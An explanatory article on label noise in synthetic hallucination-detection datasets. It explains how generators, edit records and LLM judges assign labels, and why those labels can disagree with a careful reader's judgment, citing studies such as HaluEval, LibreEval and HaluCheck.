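# Label noise in synthetic hallucination datasets: when a generator's labels do not match the text

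## How synthetic hallucination datasets get their labels

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write things that are false or unsupported by the documents they were given. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and a hallucination detector is a model or method for checking whether a text contains one. A detector typically takes a question, an answer and the evidence the answer should be based on. It then either classifies the whole answer or marks the hallucinated words.

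Researchers train and test hallucination detectors on datasets of labelled texts. Many of these datasets are synthetic, meaning that a language model, the generator, wrote the texts. The label often comes from what the generator was asked to write. For example, a dataset builder asks the generator for a false answer and labels whatever it returns "hallucinated". Sometimes that text contains no hallucination, and sometimes a text labelled correct does contain one. These wrong labels, called label noise, affect both what a detector learns and the score it gets.

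### Why builders generate their data

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained small classifiers to detect invented names, dates and citations from a language model's internal activity as it writes. This required long texts in which each name, date and citation was already labelled as invented or not. Some detectors need no training, such as those that sample several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers disagree, but measuring their accuracy still requires labelled data. Training labels often come from synthetic data. Of the six trained detectors that Huang and Lane (2026) compared in *SHAM-Bench*, three had been trained on it.

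An alternative to generating errors on purpose is to collect organic hallucinations, the errors that models make in ordinary use while trying to answer correctly. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say they did not rely on organic hallucinations for their benchmark, HaluCheck, because these errors are relatively infrequent, occur unpredictably, vary across models and cost a lot to annotate.

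How often hallucinations occur depends heavily on the model and the task. In the human-labelled outputs that Huang and Lane gathered, hallucinated words made up 3 to 4% of the text in RAGTruth, a set of responses that models wrote from supplied evidence, but 47% of the text in summaries from an older generation of systems. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, checked 900 answers from three small open models and found hallucinations in 38% of one model's answers and 51% of another's. Across their three question sets, the rate ranged from 30% to 72%. A dataset builder who wants hallucinations in half the samples, with a known mix of error types, cannot count on getting that from natural model output. *HAD* (2025), which presents a family of detectors trained mostly on synthetic errors, gives the same reason for using such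 errors but concedes that they lack some of the variety of natural ones.

Generated labels are also much cheaper than human ones. According to *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), marking up one response by hand takes about ten minutes and costs about $3.50. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) paid $0.20 per example for simpler human labels, against $0.008 for each response that GPT-4 generated with its label already attached. Unlike the $0.20, the $0.008 did not pay for anyone to read the text.

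Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, describe the usual shortcut as going "backwards", because the builder starts from the label and gets a text to fit it. The result is a prompted hallucination, an error that the generator wrote because someone told it to. A dataset built this way can have wrong labels, and, as a separate problem, its errors may not resemble organic ones, which models make without being told to. Liang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *UHGEval*, argued that it is hard to know whether models would make prompted errors on their own. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues found some support for this concern when they sorted errors in dialogue replies by type. Invented entities accounted for 5% of the errors in GPT-4's ordinary replies and 37% of those in HaluEval, the best-known prompted dataset.

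Dataset builders attach labels in four ways. They can tell the generator to write a wrong answer, have it edit a correct text and record the change, or have it write the text and the label together. The fourth way is to prompt a separate language model, the judge, to label finished text, and this is the only method in which the label comes from reading the text.

### Telling the generator to write a wrong answer

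*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng et al., 2023) used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to write 30,000 hallucinated samples, 10,000 each of answers to questions, dialogue replies and summaries. The model is long out of date, but dataset builders still use the method.

One question in HaluEval is which political party the man who officially opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. It comes from HotpotQA, an existing dataset of questions that take more than one fact to answer. Answering this one requires knowing that Anthony Eden, the former prime minister, opened the centre, a theatre in Leamington Spa, and that he was a Conservative. HaluEval uses HotpotQA's answer, "Conservative", as the correct one.

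The first stage produces candidates. ChatGPT receives the question, the right answer and a passage of relevant knowledge, along with an instruction to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The instruction describes four patterns of error, each with worked examples:

- contradicting the supplied knowledge;
- misunderstanding the question;
- answering too generally or too specifically;
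- reasoning wrongly from the knowledge.

ChatGPT writes two supposedly wrong answers to each question, one from a single prompt containing the whole instruction and one from a conversation that gives the instruction in parts.

ChatGPT is then given a second prompt to choose between the two candidates. Li and colleagues wanted the harder one, the one closer to the truth, but they asked for it indirectly. The filtering prompt tells the model to pick "the best and correct answer", and its worked examples pair a right answer with a wrong one. When the prompt is used to build the dataset, both candidates should be wrong, but the model still has to choose one. For the Royal Spa Centre question, the published result is "Labour Party".

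This filter only ranks the candidates. It has no step that rejects a winner for being true, and if one of the two had happened to be true, an instruction to choose the correct answer would have favoured it. Li and colleagues concede in their limitations section that sample quality depends on how well ChatGPT follows a complex instruction, and that the data still needs quality control.

"Labour Party" then enters the dataset as hallucinated and "Conservative" as correct. To test a model, Li and colleagues drew one of the two at random and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The label on "Labour Party" is right, since Eden was never a Labour politician, but it was fixed by the instruction before the answer was generated, not by comparing the answer with the knowledge passage.

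HaluEval also includes 5,000 samples labelled by people. Li and colleagues took user queries from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions, and sampled three ChatGPT responses to each. They kept the 5,000 queries whose responses agreed least, reasoning that a model that keeps changing its answer is probably making things up. Three people then labelled one response to each query, with the label decided by majority vote. They found hallucinations in 977 responses, or 19.5%, which probably overstates ChatGPT's usual rate because of how the queries were selected. These hallucinations are organic and were labelled by people who read the responses, so this part of the dataset has little in common with the other 30,000 samples. In a table comparing benchmarks, Qiu and colleagues describe all 35,000 samples as human-annotated model output, but that description fits only these 5,000.

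Later projects varied the method. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each chatbot reply twice, once to make it faithful and once to add hallucinations, so each label came from the instruction GPT-4 was given. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes an entry to a hallucination detection contest that supplied no annotated training data. The team created about 48,000 samples by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer questions from retrieved text and then insert a hallucination into the answer.

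### Editing a correct text and recording the change

A label for a whole answer doesn't show where the error is. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) gets the location from the editing process. For its programming samples, it uses SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues and the fixes that resolved them, and treats each fix as a correct answer. A language model proposes a small change by giving the original string and a false replacement. An ordinary program then makes the substitution, so the exact position of the altered characters is known. In the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, only the invented name `set_active_device` is labeled.

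To avoid bad labels, the program also discards an edit if the original string does not occur exactly once, the replacement changes nothing, the altered part covers too much of the answer, or the supposedly invented name already appears in the evidence. Roughly half of the attempted code edits pass these checks. Qiu and colleagues label HaluCheck's altered Wikipedia passages in much the same way, keeping each original span with its false counterpart.

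This record is stronger evidence than an instruction because it proves that the text changed, but it does not prove that the change made the text false. If "Conservative" were replaced with "Tory" in the Royal Spa Centre answer, the record would mark a synonym as a hallucinated span. Such cases seem to be uncommon in the code samples. When Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 code samples in their test set, they reclassified 5 as clean, removed 23 others for faults such as edits that changed nothing, and tightened the boundaries of 235 spans. However, these samples had already passed an automatic filter, and their correct answers were real fixes. Some of the other sources had no correct answer, so a language model wrote that too, and the "clean" label is accurate only if the model made no mistakes.

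### Writing the text and the label together

The generator can also label errors as it inserts them. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* uses this method to create training data for its detector, FAVA. ChatGPT first paraphrases a Wikipedia passage into another genre, such as a blog post or a tweet. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserts six types of error one after another, marking each deletion and insertion with tags that name the type. A script strips out the tags to leave the erroneous passage, and the tagged changes become the labels. The project made about 35,000 training samples for roughly $3,000.

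No separate program makes the substitution here, so the labels depend entirely on the generator's record of what it changed. The script can drop samples that break the tagging rules, but it can't distinguish a tag around a harmless rewording from a tag around a real error. It also can't detect errors the generator introduced by accident while paraphrasing, because they have no tags.

*C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates its examples and labels in several steps. One model (Qwen-2-72B-Instruct) reads a Chinese reference document and writes a question with its correct answer, then several hallucinated answers, and finally a label for the type of error in each. The model bases the type label partly on the hallucinated answer it has already written, whereas the label "hallucinated" comes from the request to write such an answer. Human annotators checked 300 items of each kind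 and accepted 96% of the correct answers and 92% of the hallucinated ones, but only 76% of the type labels. With an added verification step, these figures rose to 99%, 99% and 94%.

### Handing finished text to a judge

In the fourth method, models answer as well as they can, so any errors are not deliberate, and the answers are labelled afterwards. Obeso and colleagues had Claude, with access to web search, check long answers by other models and mark each name, date or citation as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information, then counted the last two as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues describe a simpler version as common practice in question answering, where an automatic labeller compares the model's answer with a short reference answer without looking anything up.

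Labels assigned by reading the text can still be wrong. When Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels, a human annotator agreed with 84% of them, though the sample of 50 items leaves a wide margin of error. In a second check, they planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Liang and colleagues used a more thorough process for UHGEval. Five Chinese models continued news articles without being asked to make errors, GPT-4 marked doubtful keywords, and people then rechecked every marking against the original article. The final dataset kept 5,141 of 17,714 candidates.

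### Two labels for every sample

Every sample in a synthetic dataset has an assigned label and a content label. The assigned label is based on how the sample was made, and it is the only one recorded in the dataset. The content label is the one a careful reader would give the text under a stated criterion. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two such criteria. Faithfulness requires a given source or reference to support everything in the text, while factual correctness requires the text to contain no false claims, whether or not the reference mentions them.

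Label noise is disagreement between the assigned label and the content label. It is either a failed injection, where a sample is labelled hallucinated but its text contains no hallucination, or a missed hallucination, where a sample is labelled faithful but its text contains one. The two answers in the table that produce a disagreement are invented for illustration.

| | The text contains a hallucination | The text contains no hallucination |
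|---|---|---|
| **Assigned label: hallucinated** | Labels agree: "Labour Party" | Failed injection: "Conservative and Unionist Party", the same party's full name |
| **Assigned label: faithful** | Missed hallucination: "Liberal", had HotpotQA recorded the wrong party | Labels agree: "Conservative" |

Chen and colleagues trace failed injections to generators that do not follow the instruction, and missed hallucinations to unintended errors in the samples meant to be clean. The two need not be equally common. When Zhang, Gangal and colleagues had people check GPT-4's rewrites of 100 chatbot replies, only 5% of the versions written to hallucinate were faithful, while 49% of the versions written to be faithful were not. Of the 100 original replies, 59 were already unfaithful, and GPT-4 repaired just 11 of those. HaluEval avoids this problem in its question-answering part by taking the correct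 answer from HotpotQA instead of asking a model to write one.

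## Why the assigned label is often wrong

Labelling a sample by the instruction given to the generator assumes that a generator told to write an error does so, and that text labelled faithful contains no errors. Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024), in *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, saw both assumptions fail. They needed training data for a hallucination detection contest, so they trained six small add-ons for LLaMA2-7B, an open model. For each of three tasks, one add-on was meant to write correct outputs and another to write hallucinations, and each sample was labelled only by which add-on had written it. The team found that samples labelled hallucinated often contained no hallucination, and that some samples labelled correct did contain one.

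They gave no rates, and their generator was weak. It was LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, with add-ons trained on at most 211 examples each. But projects with much stronger generators have run into the same two problems.

### How an injection fails

Suppose a generator receives this invented passage and an instruction to write something false about it:

> The Ashby Clock Museum opened in 1931 in a former grain store. It owns about 4,000 clocks and displays 212 of them. It closes on Mondays and on Christmas Day.

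The generator may give the right answer despite being asked for a wrong one. If it writes the correct opening year, "1931", the dataset still records the answer as a hallucination. *HAD* reports that some of its own injected errors were faulty because the generator did not follow the instruction or misunderstood the type of error requested, and either fault can lead to this mislabeling. The generator, GPT-4o, was given a definition of each error type and three worked examples, but a later check, also by GPT-4o, still rejected more than a sixth of the results.

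An edit can also change the wording without changing the meaning. If the generator replaces "a former grain store" with "an old granary", the dataset correctly records that the text was edited but wrongly labels the edit as a hallucination.

Sometimes the new statement is also true. Suppose the question is which day the museum closes, the answer on file is "Monday", and the generator produces "Christmas Day". The answers differ, but the passage supports both. This can happen with any question that has more than one right answer.

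A harder case is a detail that is true but missing from the passage. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a summary that places an event in Cardiff. A reader could not infer the location from the source article, but a web search confirmed it. Whether such a detail counts as a failed injection depends on whether the dataset is about faithfulness or factual correctness.

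Older summarisation systems rarely added true details by accident. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), human assessors checked information that the systems had added without support from the article, and found that only 6.6% of one system's additions and 2.2% of another's were true. These systems had little factual knowledge, and nobody had instructed them to make errors. A modern generator has far more knowledge and may add true details more often, although instructing it to be wrong makes true details less likely.

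An omission or exaggeration can be too slight to count as an error. The word "impressive" in "The museum owns an impressive 4,000 clocks" doesn't make the sentence false. "The museum closes on Mondays" leaves out the Christmas Day closure, but most readers would forgive that. Dataset builders make this problem more likely when they ask for subtle errors to increase difficulty, because subtler errors leave the sample closer to having no error at all.

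Finally, the text may contain an error, but the record marks the wrong words. For example, the generator writes that the museum "opened in 1913 in a former grain store" but reports "grain store" as the phrase it changed. The label for the whole sample is right, but the word labels mark a correct phrase as false and miss the false year. *HAD* lists misidentified spans as the third fault. In their review of code samples, Kovács and colleagues corrected far more span boundaries than labels, so span errors may be more common than outright failures in edited data.

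### Prompted and actual errors in LibreEval

*LibreEval*, a dataset and report released in 2025 by Arize, a company that sells software for evaluating AI applications, shows how often a prompt to hallucinate can fail. Arize collected passages from ten websites on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B) wrote questions about the passages, then answered questions with the passage provided. Arize prompted the models to make a sincere attempt at 22,165 of the English answers. For the other 30,679, a script randomly selected a prompt to produce one type of hallucination.

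A council of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 7B, then labelled every answer "factual" or "hallucinated" by majority vote. Each model received the question, the passage and the answer. Of the 30,679 answers written under a prompt to hallucinate, the council labelled 15,079 (49%) factual.

Arize released each answer with the council's majority vote as its label, so the 15,079 answers that the council judged to be failed injections are labelled factual. If Arize had labelled its data by prompt, as HaluEval did, those answers would have made up 49% of the samples labelled hallucinated. That figure is not an error rate for the published dataset.

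The failure rate varied greatly with the type of error requested:

| What the prompt asked for | Answers the council judged factual |
|---|---|
| Plausible information that nobody could verify | 27.76% |
| A "very subtle exaggeration" | 46.42% |
| Outdated information presented as current | 48.62% |
| An answer that seems complete but omits critical details | 90.83% in the appendix, 87.53% in the discussion |
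| A sincere answer, for comparison | 87.53% in the appendix |

Arize's report gives 87.53% as the rate for omissions in its discussion section but as the rate for sincere answers in its appendix. The appendix is probably right, because another table counts 12,853 factual answers among 14,684 sincere English ones, which is 87.53%. If so, the discussion section copied the wrong figure, and the rate for omissions is 90.83%. The match also suggests that Arize calculated the rates by type on a smaller set of English answers than the 52,844 in its main count. In that smaller set, 41% of the answers written under a prompt to hallucinate were judged factual, compared with 48% to 50% for Spanish, French and Portuguese.

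The failure rates rise as the prompt asks for less new content. An unverifiable statement requires the model to add a claim that the passage lacks, while an exaggeration or outdated fact only changes an existing claim, and an omission adds nothing. Arize's text gives no failure rate for its two remaining prompts, which asked for wrong names, dates or places and for wrong relationships between things, but it describes the results as close to what the prompts requested.

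Arize defined a hallucination as information that appears in neither the question nor the passage, so an answer can omit half the passage without hallucinating. According to the council, models told to leave out critical details hallucinated slightly less often than models told to answer sincerely. Arize concludes that the models largely resist writing incomplete answers, but the omission prompt's 90.83% failure rate includes both answers that left nothing out and answers whose gaps the judges did not count. The judges also applied the definition inconsistently, sometimes classing a hallucinated answer as incomplete. When they did so for answers written under a prompt to hallucinate, all three agreed only 35.8% of the time. If the script used its six prompts equally often, excluding the omission prompt would lower the overall failure rate from 49% to about 41%.

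For the other types, Arize suggests that developers train many models to avoid hallucinating, so the instruction to hallucinate works against that training. This is plausible, but the report includes no test of it.

All these figures depend on the judges, and two of the three judges had also written many of the answers. Arize describes the results as an approximation, not ground truth, although its staff found the council right on 92% of the 100 answers they reviewed by hand. A verdict of "factual" does not prove that an injection failed, since a judge can overlook an error. Claude missed about one in five of the errors that Obeso and colleagues planted to test it, in every case because it had not marked the relevant words for checking. If Arize's council also overlooked one hallucination in five and never flagged a clean answer, the true share of failed injections would be 36%. This is only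 a rough illustration because the two tasks differ, but that share would still be too large to ignore.

A prompt can also produce a real hallucination of the wrong type. Among the answers written under the prompt for wrong relationships, 31.45% contained a wrong name, date, place or object instead. Only 18.06% of the answers to the prompt for unverifiable information were judged unverifiable, while 27.76% were judged factual. Some of this disagreement comes from the judging, because the type of an error is harder to label than its presence. *HIVE* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, includes a human audit of 120 automatically labelled answers. The automatic labels were right 92.5% of the time about whether an answer was hallucinated, but only 78.3% of the time about the type. The human annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time about whether an answer was hallucinated and 83%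 of the time about the type. Type labels taken from the prompt can therefore be wrong because the generator strayed from the requested type or because the categories overlap.

### Why edits to agent trajectories fail more often

Editing a correct text gives the builder more control than asking for a false answer. HaluCheck, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, has much better figures than LibreEval, though they describe samples that had already passed a strict filter. Three large open models made the edits, and all three then scored every sample. A sample stayed in the dataset only if each model scored it above a threshold. People then inspected 100 samples from each of four subsets:

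| Subset | Valid samples | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Chinese | 100% | 97.74% |
| Text, English | 100% | 98.19% |
| Agent trajectories, Chinese | 99% | 84.10% |
| Agent trajectories, English | 95% | 92.19% |

The right-hand column, which Qiu and colleagues call perturbation validity, appears to count individual edits, since 100 samples could not produce a figure such as 97.74%. This would explain how every text sample could be valid when about 2% of the edits were not. A text often contains several edits, and if one fails, the sample's label is still correct as long as another edit made the text false. The failed edit still gives a detector a wrong span to learn from. The inspectors were also confirming labels they already knew, which is easier than finding the errors unaided and probably raises the figures.

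An agent trajectory records a model carrying out a task in several steps. It contains the user's request, the model's reasoning, its calls to tools such as a search engine or database, and the results of those calls. In the Chinese trajectories, about one edit in six was invalid.

The editing procedure accounts for part of the difference. Most edits to a text are local. One HaluCheck passage describes an Israeli music duo based in Tel Aviv, and changing the city to Reykjavik makes the sentence false whatever the next sentence says. In a trajectory, the generator changes one turn and then rewrites the later turns to fit, keeping the number of turns the same. Any of these rewrites can go wrong. Suppose an agent must book a flight for 20 May and the generator changes the date in its search to 21 May. If a later turn still reports flights for 20 May, the trajectory has an inconsistency that the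 builder did not plan. If the later turn corrects the date, the planted error becomes a mistake that the agent noticed and fixed.

Errors in a trajectory are also harder to define. A reader can check a city against an encyclopedia, but has to judge an agent's step against the user's request, the tool definitions and everything that happened before. Some edits are still clearly errors, as in one HaluCheck sample where a database returns the ID number 5 and the altered agent reports 8.

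Edits to plans can be much harder to label. In another sample, an agent has to identify a 2014 science fiction thriller and knows that an Australian called Rob Jenkins acted in it. The original plan is to search for his films. The altered plan adds that the agent should look at Australian productions first, because local actors often star in them. The search query, "Rob Jenkins movies", doesn't mention Australia. HaluCheck labels the new plan a hallucination because it introduces a premise that nothing in the task supports. A reader could just as well call it a sensible guess that did not affect the search.

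On average, the models tested on the benchmark recognised 83.9% of the trajectories with a misread tool result and 82.4% of those with a faulty tool call, but only 73.3% of those with an altered plan. Qiu and colleagues conclude that planning errors are harder to detect. But part of the gap could come from altered plans that contain no real error. The validity figures cannot show whether it does, because they do not separate plans from tool calls.

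### Errors in the samples labelled faithful

A dataset also needs samples without hallucinations, and the easiest way to get them is to ask a model to answer properly. Some of those answers will contain organic errors, as Chen and colleagues warn. LibreEval's council judged 1,984 of the 22,165 sincere English answers hallucinated, or 9%, even though the models were given the relevant passage. In a separate LibreEval table comparing languages, the rate is 12% for English and between 16% and 20% for Spanish, French and Portuguese.

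These rates depend partly on the questions. Arize had some questions written to be contradictory, unsolvable or likely to cause hallucinations. Models did worst on those that required advanced reasoning and made the fewest errors on ordinary questions. Choosing difficult questions to make a dataset challenging therefore tends to leave more hallucinations among the samples labelled faithful.

The errors in sincere answers also differed in kind from those the prompts produced. Most were omissions and wrong relationships, while exaggerations, outdated facts and unverifiable claims were rare. A dataset builder who checks the samples labeled faithful only for the types of error injected into the others could miss most of their errors.

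Other builders avoid unintended model errors by taking the faithful text from an existing dataset, as HaluEval did with HotpotQA's answers. Any wrong answers in that dataset are then labeled faithful. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, considered using NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts, to test hallucination detectors for Galileo, a company that sells them. They had ChatGPT answer the questions from summaries of the stories, then asked GPT-4 to look for hallucinations. GPT-4 marked 8% of ChatGPT's answers as hallucinated, and 12% of the dataset's own reference answers, which were supposed to be correct.

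Friel and Sanyal found that many of NarrativeQA's questions were badly posed because the summary did not contain the answer. This was surprising, since the question writers had worked from the summaries alone. Most of ChatGPT's hallucinations came from these questions. The 12% figure is an early result from a long-outdated model, and some of it may reflect GPT-4's own mistakes. Friel and Sanyal had found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but on a different dataset. They dropped NarrativeQA, partly because its labels were too noisy.

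Reference summaries can also be a problem because their writers often knew more than was in the source document. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a method for checking summaries, gives an example from the news. The source mentions only a "Ms Wood", while the reference summary gives her first name, Leanne, and describes her as the leader of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. Both details were true at the time, but neither is in the source. A dataset that uses this summary as its faithful sample trains a detector to accept names and job titles that are missing from the source.

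Some additions are inaccurate. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) describes a human-written summary that mentions "three months" when the article refers only to two incidents within several months. *SummVis* (2021), a tool for comparing summaries with their sources, revealed a reference summary in the widely used CNN/DailyMail collection that names a Timothy Winslow, who does not appear in the article. A model trained on the same collection copied several sentences of the article correctly and then added a "David Wheeler", who does not appear there either. *SummVis* suggests that the model may have learned to add names from the faulty references.

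*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) checked 50 human-written reference summaries of charts and found that 20 contained information missing from the chart. With only 50 summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half. The study found a similar pattern in a larger dataset from the same source. It also notes that the extra information makes the summaries more interesting, which helps explain why people include it.

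*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* provides similar evidence from XSum, a set of BBC articles each paired with a one-sentence summary written by a journalist. Assessors marked unsupported information in the journalists' summaries and in those of four neural systems. The amount in the journalists' summaries differed significantly from the amount in two of the systems' summaries, but not from the other two. The study then tested whether the systems' additions were true, but left out the journalists' summaries because "they were presumably factual". That may be a fair assumption for a BBC journalist, but a factual summary is still wrongly labeled "faithful" if it adds information that the article does not support.

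Rewriting can introduce errors even when the original text was correct. Dataset builders often have a model paraphrase the correct text so that the faithful and hallucinated samples share a style. If the paraphrase of the museum passage says the museum "displays over 4,000 clocks", the faithful sample contains a hallucination, and the hallucinated sample made from it contains one more error than the record shows. Rewriting can also leave old errors in place. In the test by Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, GPT-4 repaired few of the unfaithful chatbot replies.

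### Labels computed by comparing two texts

Some datasets use a program to label each word by comparing an altered text with the original. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) describe this method in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*. To create the altered text, they randomly removed or replaced words in a correct sentence, such as a reference translation, then gave the result to BART, a model that restores corrupted text. BART did not have the source document, so it had to fill the gaps with words of its own.

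A program then computed the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the new sentence into the original. It labeled every word in the new sentence that it had to delete or substitute "hallucinated", and every other word "faithful".

Take an invented pair of sentences:

- **Original:** The minister opened the theatre in 1972.
- **Altered:** The minister opened the playhouse in 1974.

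The program marks both "playhouse" and "1974" as hallucinated, although only the year is wrong, because edit distance does not measure meaning. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, notes the same limitation in a common measure of translation quality that is based on edit distance and recognises only exact word matches. The rule also conflicts with the definition Zhou and colleagues gave their human annotators, which does not count a paraphrase of the source as a hallucination. They acknowledge that edit distance cannot guarantee correct labels, but found the labels good enough to train a useful detector.

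The rule can also miss an error when dropping a word reverses a sentence's meaning. Zhou and colleagues describe "this is a book" as a hallucination when the source is "this is not a book". The program only has to insert "not" to turn the false sentence back into the source. It deletes and substitutes nothing, so it labels every word of the false sentence faithful.

Zhou and colleagues did not count how many labels were wrong, but their detector may have learned from such labels to treat harmless synonyms as errors. On summaries from four systems, it marked between 49% and 58% of the words as hallucinated, while human annotators marked between 38% and 53%. It marked more than the annotators did for every system. However, the detector could read only the first part of a long article, so it may instead have flagged words that the rest of the article supported. On translations, where length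 was less of an issue, it did not mark too many words overall.

The same rule is still used to label translation errors. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a collection of translations involving Indian languages, labelled 40,685 passages by marking a translated word as bad if a human corrector replaced or deleted it. To test the method, the project applied the rule to passages that already had published labels and matched them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.963. But the published labels came from the same kind of comparison, so the test shows that the rule is consistent but provides little evidence about whether each marked word was a mistake. The labels do have one advantage over those of Zhou and colleagues, because a human corrector usually has some reason to change a word, while BART replaced words only because a program had removed them.

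Zhou and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the correct text before damaging it, which combines this kind of noise with the errors that rewriting adds. Paraphrasing helped the detector slightly on translation but seriously harmed it on summaries. When a summarisation model did the paraphrasing, the detector's F1 score fell from 61.70 to 38.16. This score combines the share of the detector's marks that were right with the share of hallucinated words it found. Its marks were about as accurate as before, but it found only 29% of the hallucinated words, down from 67%.

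They attribute the fall to hallucinations that the summarisation model had added. The program compared each altered sentence with the paraphrase, so it counted any error already in the paraphrase as faithful, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to miss similar errors. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the score still fell to 43.55 when they repeated the test with a system that copies sentences from the article and so has little room to invent anything. They attribute that fall to the difference in style between the copied sentences and the summaries in the test. Style could also explain some of the fall to 38.16, since those paraphrases also differed from the original references.

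## When the label and the reader apply different criteria

Most of the wrong labels described so far come from a mistake by a generator, a program or the writer of a reference answer. But a label can also differ from a careful reader's judgment when nobody has made a mistake, because the dataset builder and the reader define hallucination differently. The true but unsupported mention of Cardiff was one such case. The number of failed injections in a dataset therefore depends partly on the definition used to count them.

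### The two criteria as formulas

Valjakka and colleagues wrote faithfulness and factual correctness as two formulas. In slightly simpler notation, *a* is a model's answer, *C*(*a*) is the set of claims it makes, *R* is the set of reference answers on file, and a result of 1 means "hallucinated":

$$y_{\text{faith}}=1\iff\exists\,c\in C(a):\ \neg\,\text{supports}(R,c)$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}=1\iff\exists\,c\in C(a):\ \text{contradicts}(R,c)\ \lor\ \left(\text{specific}(c)\land\text{false}(c)\right)$$

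The first formula gives 1 if the answer contains any claim *c* that the reference does not support. The second gives 1 only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a claim is false and specific enough to check, such as a name, date or number. The two formulas can therefore give different labels when the reference does not address a claim.

One question in the study asks for J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, and the reference answer is "The Catcher in the Rye". The second answer below is shortened from a model's answer, and the others are invented.

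| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The Catcher in the Rye | 0 | 0 |
| The Catcher in the Rye, published in 1951 | 1 | 0 |
| The Catcher in the Rye, published in 1961 | 1 | 1 |
| Franny and Zooey | 1 | 1 |

The criteria disagree on only one of these four cases, the correct answer with a true extra detail. The reference doesn't give a publication date, so 1951 is unsupported, but it is the right year. The third answer names the right novel but gives a wrong date, so it fails the correctness criterion, which applies to the whole text.

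The formulas also give different results for claims too vague to check. The model's full answer included the claim that the novel is a classic of modern American literature. The reference doesn't support this, so the first formula gives 1. The second gives 0 because the claim isn't a specific fact, so nobody has to decide whether it is true.

If the reference is accurate, any factually incorrect answer is also unfaithful. This no longer holds when the reference is wrong. For example, if the file gave the title with the incorrect date 1961, an answer repeating that date would be faithful to the file but false.

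### How much the criterion changes the labels

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues chose 300 questions, about 100 each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered all 300, which produced the 900 answers. Human annotators then applied the correctness criterion by first comparing each answer with the reference, then checking Wikipedia or searching the web if the reference didn't settle a claim.

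One annotator labelled all 900 answers. A second independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271. Cohen's kappa was 0.808, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least on TruthfulQA, where kappa was 0.690.

Seven judges labelled the same answers under several prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and ruled out the use of external knowledge. The correctness prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details, and specified that a claim's absence from the reference was not in itself a contradiction. The table shows each judge's agreement with the first annotator as the range of kappa across the three models' answers.

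| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 to 0.306 | 0.619 to 0.779 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 to 0.530 | 0.626 to 0.770 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 to 0.592 | 0.601 to 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 to 0.740 | 0.706 to 0.764 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 to 0.567 | 0.496 to 0.623 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 to 0.376 | 0.428 to 0.607 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.227 to 0.370 | 0.218 to 0.470 |

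GPT-5.4's results changed the most between prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, while the annotator flagged 153. Across all 900 answers, it flagged 381 of the 499 that the annotator considered clean. Under the correctness prompt, it flagged only 76 of those 499, but it missed 47 of the 401 hallucinations, up from 4.

GPT-5.4 was prompted to flag anything the reference didn't support, so its 381 flags are mistakes only if the labels are meant to record factual correctness.

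Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 of the 499 clean answers under the same faithfulness prompt, so it had much less room to improve. It seems to have applied the prompt loosely and accepted true details that the wording forbids, though Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate the cause. This looser approach looks better when measured against these human labels, but GPT-5.4 might be the better choice for a builder who wants strict faithfulness labels. The study has no human faithfulness labels to test this.

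Llama-3-8B was the exception. With the correctness prompt, its agreement rose on Gemma's answers but fell on Mistral's and on its own. It became too lenient, missing 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. All seven judges had passed a check with six simple examples of the correctness rule, so Llama could follow the rule in easy cases but failed to apply it to real answers.

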